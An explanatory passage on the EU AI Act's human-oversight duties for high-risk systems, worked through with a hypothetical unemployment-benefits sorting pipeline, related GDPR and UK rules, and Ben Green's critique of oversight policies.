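The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who can spot a wrong refusal but needs a manager's permission to change it arguably lacks the authority. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list of uses makes or helps make decisions about them. The Home Office doesn't do this for asylum claimants in Britain.

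If a deployer has reason to think a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the law, lists a similar duty for providers. Six months may be too short if someone appeals against a decision eight months later. The logs may also leave out what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium website, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing how it was carried out for a specific decision. To show how it was carried out, an organisation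 would need to record which model version made the recommendation and what information was on the reviewer's screen.

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The data can reveal faults that no single deployer would notice. If 20 agencies use the same software and each sees two odd refusals a month, only the provider can see all 40.

### Which systems the duty covers

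The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and has to pass an outside assessment. Breast screening software such as Transpara would probably qualify this way. The second is that its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness.

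The insurer described earlier would probably fall outside the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, classes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not managing health insurance claims. Writing software and counting themes in consultations aren't on the list either, so Article 14 would not apply to most of the pipelines in the earlier cases, even if they ran in the EU.

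A system that sorts public benefits claims is high-risk if it recommends whether to grant a claim, decides which claims to handle first, or flags possible fraud for an official to investigate. Flagging counts because it can delay or suspend a payment even if the official later clears the claimant. A system that only identifies which office should assess a claim is not on the high-risk list.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. But the Commission's examples exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, because it performs a narrow task and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The Home Office has a similar rule for its asylum summaries but has published no evidence that caseworkers follow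 it. An agency could use such a rule to claim the exemption, and so avoid the duties that might have shown whether staff followed it.

### When the duty applies

The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duty would have applied to the listed uses.

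If a system is already in use when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that introduces a system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

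The chapter on monitoring after sale should have little practical effect before December 2027. The Omnibus didn't postpone it, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

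### A pipeline that sorts benefit claims

Suppose an agency receives 2,000 claims for unemployment benefit a day. Its AI system checks each one against tax and employment records, proposes to grant 1,700 and refuse 200, and flags 100 for possible fraud. The system is high-risk on the Commission's examples. The following measures would plausibly satisfy Article 14:

| What staff must be able to do | What the agency and its supplier could provide |
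|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Alerts about unusual results and a random sample of grants |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Blind review of the sample and tests with planted errors |
| Interpret its output | The rule and the records behind each proposed refusal |
| Override or reverse it | A caseworker's decision on every refusal and fraud flag, and the power to reopen old cases |
| Stop it safely | One named official who can halt the sorting while existing payments continue |

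The escalation rule sends 300 claims a day to caseworkers. At 15 minutes each, these claims take 75 hours, or ten people working seven and a half hours each. Approving all 2,000 claims would take 67 people.

The grants go out without approval, so the agency checks a random sample of 60 a day. It checks the amounts too, since an underpaid claimant also loses money. After a week with no errors among 300 grants, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, or 85 wrong grants out of 8,500. The agency might accept that rate for small overpayments it can recover, but probably not for underpayments that leave people unable to pay their rent.

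Alerts can detect a sudden change, such as a broken link to the tax records. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of a proposed refusal, the daily number varies around 200 with a standard deviation of about 13, so chance would rarely trigger an alert set at 240. A fault that added 20 wrong refusals a day would usually not trigger this alert either. Over a week, however, it would raise the total from 1,000 to 1,100, which is more than three standard deviations above normal, since the weekly standard deviation is 30. The agency should therefore set both daily and weekly alerts, and adjust them for predictable changes such as seasonal layoffs.

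Stopping the system would add 1,700 claims a day to the backlog, because the ten caseworkers can decide only 300 a day. An official who knows this may hesitate to stop it. The agency needs a fallback, such as provisional payments or its previous software. It also needs logs that identify all the claims the faulty system handled, so that caseworkers can reopen them.

### What standards and guidance leave open

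Article 14 doesn't specify how many grants the agency must sample, how many errors caseworkers may miss or how quickly someone must answer an alert. No authority has yet enforced it, so there are no decisions to learn from.

A draft European standard on human oversight may answer some of these questions. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. This classification supports the reading that the law doesn't require approval of each output. The draft also covers reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The public could comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's catalogue entry, and the final text may differ. The standards on logging are also unfinished. Two were in progress in June, according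 to *Two standards, one architecture* by the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith (2026).

The Commission's draft guidelines help an agency determine whether its system is high-risk, but they do not explain how to comply. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). It also planned separate guidelines that year on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers (European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already written a practical guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

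The division of responsibility between supplier and agency is also unsettled. Suppose caseworkers miss most wrong refusals because the screen shows a score without reasons. The supplier may have failed to make the output interpretable, or the agency to train its staff, and each could blame the other.

### Separate rules on solely automated decisions

Data protection law already limits decisions that a machine makes alone, so the agency can't wait until 2027 to think about human involvement. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that organisations planning for the AI Act look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for guidance.

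Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

Adding a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt an automated decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. If one official at a public agency signed 200 automated refusals in an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, the agency would struggle to show that a person had decided them. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about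 SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a refusal proposed by the public agency's system might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

Article 22 can also be stricter than Article 14. Its wording makes no exception for favourable decisions, so the 1,700 automatic grants would probably need a basis in law even though Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve them. Germany's social code provides one by allowing fully automated decisions on benefits when nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. This condition is also a kind of escalation rule, because it leaves the other cases to officials.

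The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

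British law is now more permissive about automated decisions. An organisation can fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it informs them, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British agency could therefore openly automate some refusals and offer review afterwards. If it claimed that its officials made the decisions, it would have to show that their involvement was meaningful.

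### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind may do harm if people can't perform the oversight they require. Most of the 41 policies he examines assume that officials can recognise when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it in those cases. Green cites research in which people followed bad advice, and often made the results worse when they overruled an algorithm.

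An oversight rule can then help an agency defend a tool it should not be using. When critics object that the tool is inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that an official always makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the official who failed to correct the tool takes the blame instead of the people who chose it.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed applications that a risk model had scored as high-risk, but nobody told them why the scores were high. Article 14 would help somewhat in such a case, because it requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output. It would not by itself ensure that they disagreed with a score when they should.

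Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review both before the agency adopted the algorithm.

### Whether the duty can be tested

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that an agency can measure whether its oversight is effective. The benefits agency could mix 100 wrong refusals with correct ones and give them all to caseworkers as ordinary work. Without the correct refusals, a caseworker who overturned everything would get a perfect score. If caseworkers corrected 90 of the 100 wrong refusals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 95%, so the agency could reasonably claim that they catch more than 80% of wrong refusals. If they corrected 45 out of 50, the interval would start at 78%, which is too low to support that claim.

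Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether human oversight works. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better approval prompts helped volunteers refuse more unsafe requests, which suggests that a duty on the designer can improve oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far when it contends that there is no evidence that human oversight works. But Anthropic's paid testers, who weren't expecting danger, approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Neither group was deciding benefit claims, so a benefits agency would have to test its own staff.

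A failed test of oversight also needs consequences. A system could hardly be called effectively overseen if caseworkers missed most of its wrong refusals, but Article 14 sets no pass mark, so an agency could respond with only a little more training. Under Green's stricter proposal, an agency that couldn't show its oversight worked would have no justification for using the tool. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could narrow the gap between the two if the final version requires providers to meet a stated result.

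Even a demanding test would answer only part of Green's objection. It could show that caseworkers notice when the system misapplies the eligibility rules, but a caseworker who correctly applied an unfair rule would always pass. Whether an agency should use software to look for fraud among unemployed people is a political question, and it isn't settled by showing that caseworkers catch most of the system's errors.
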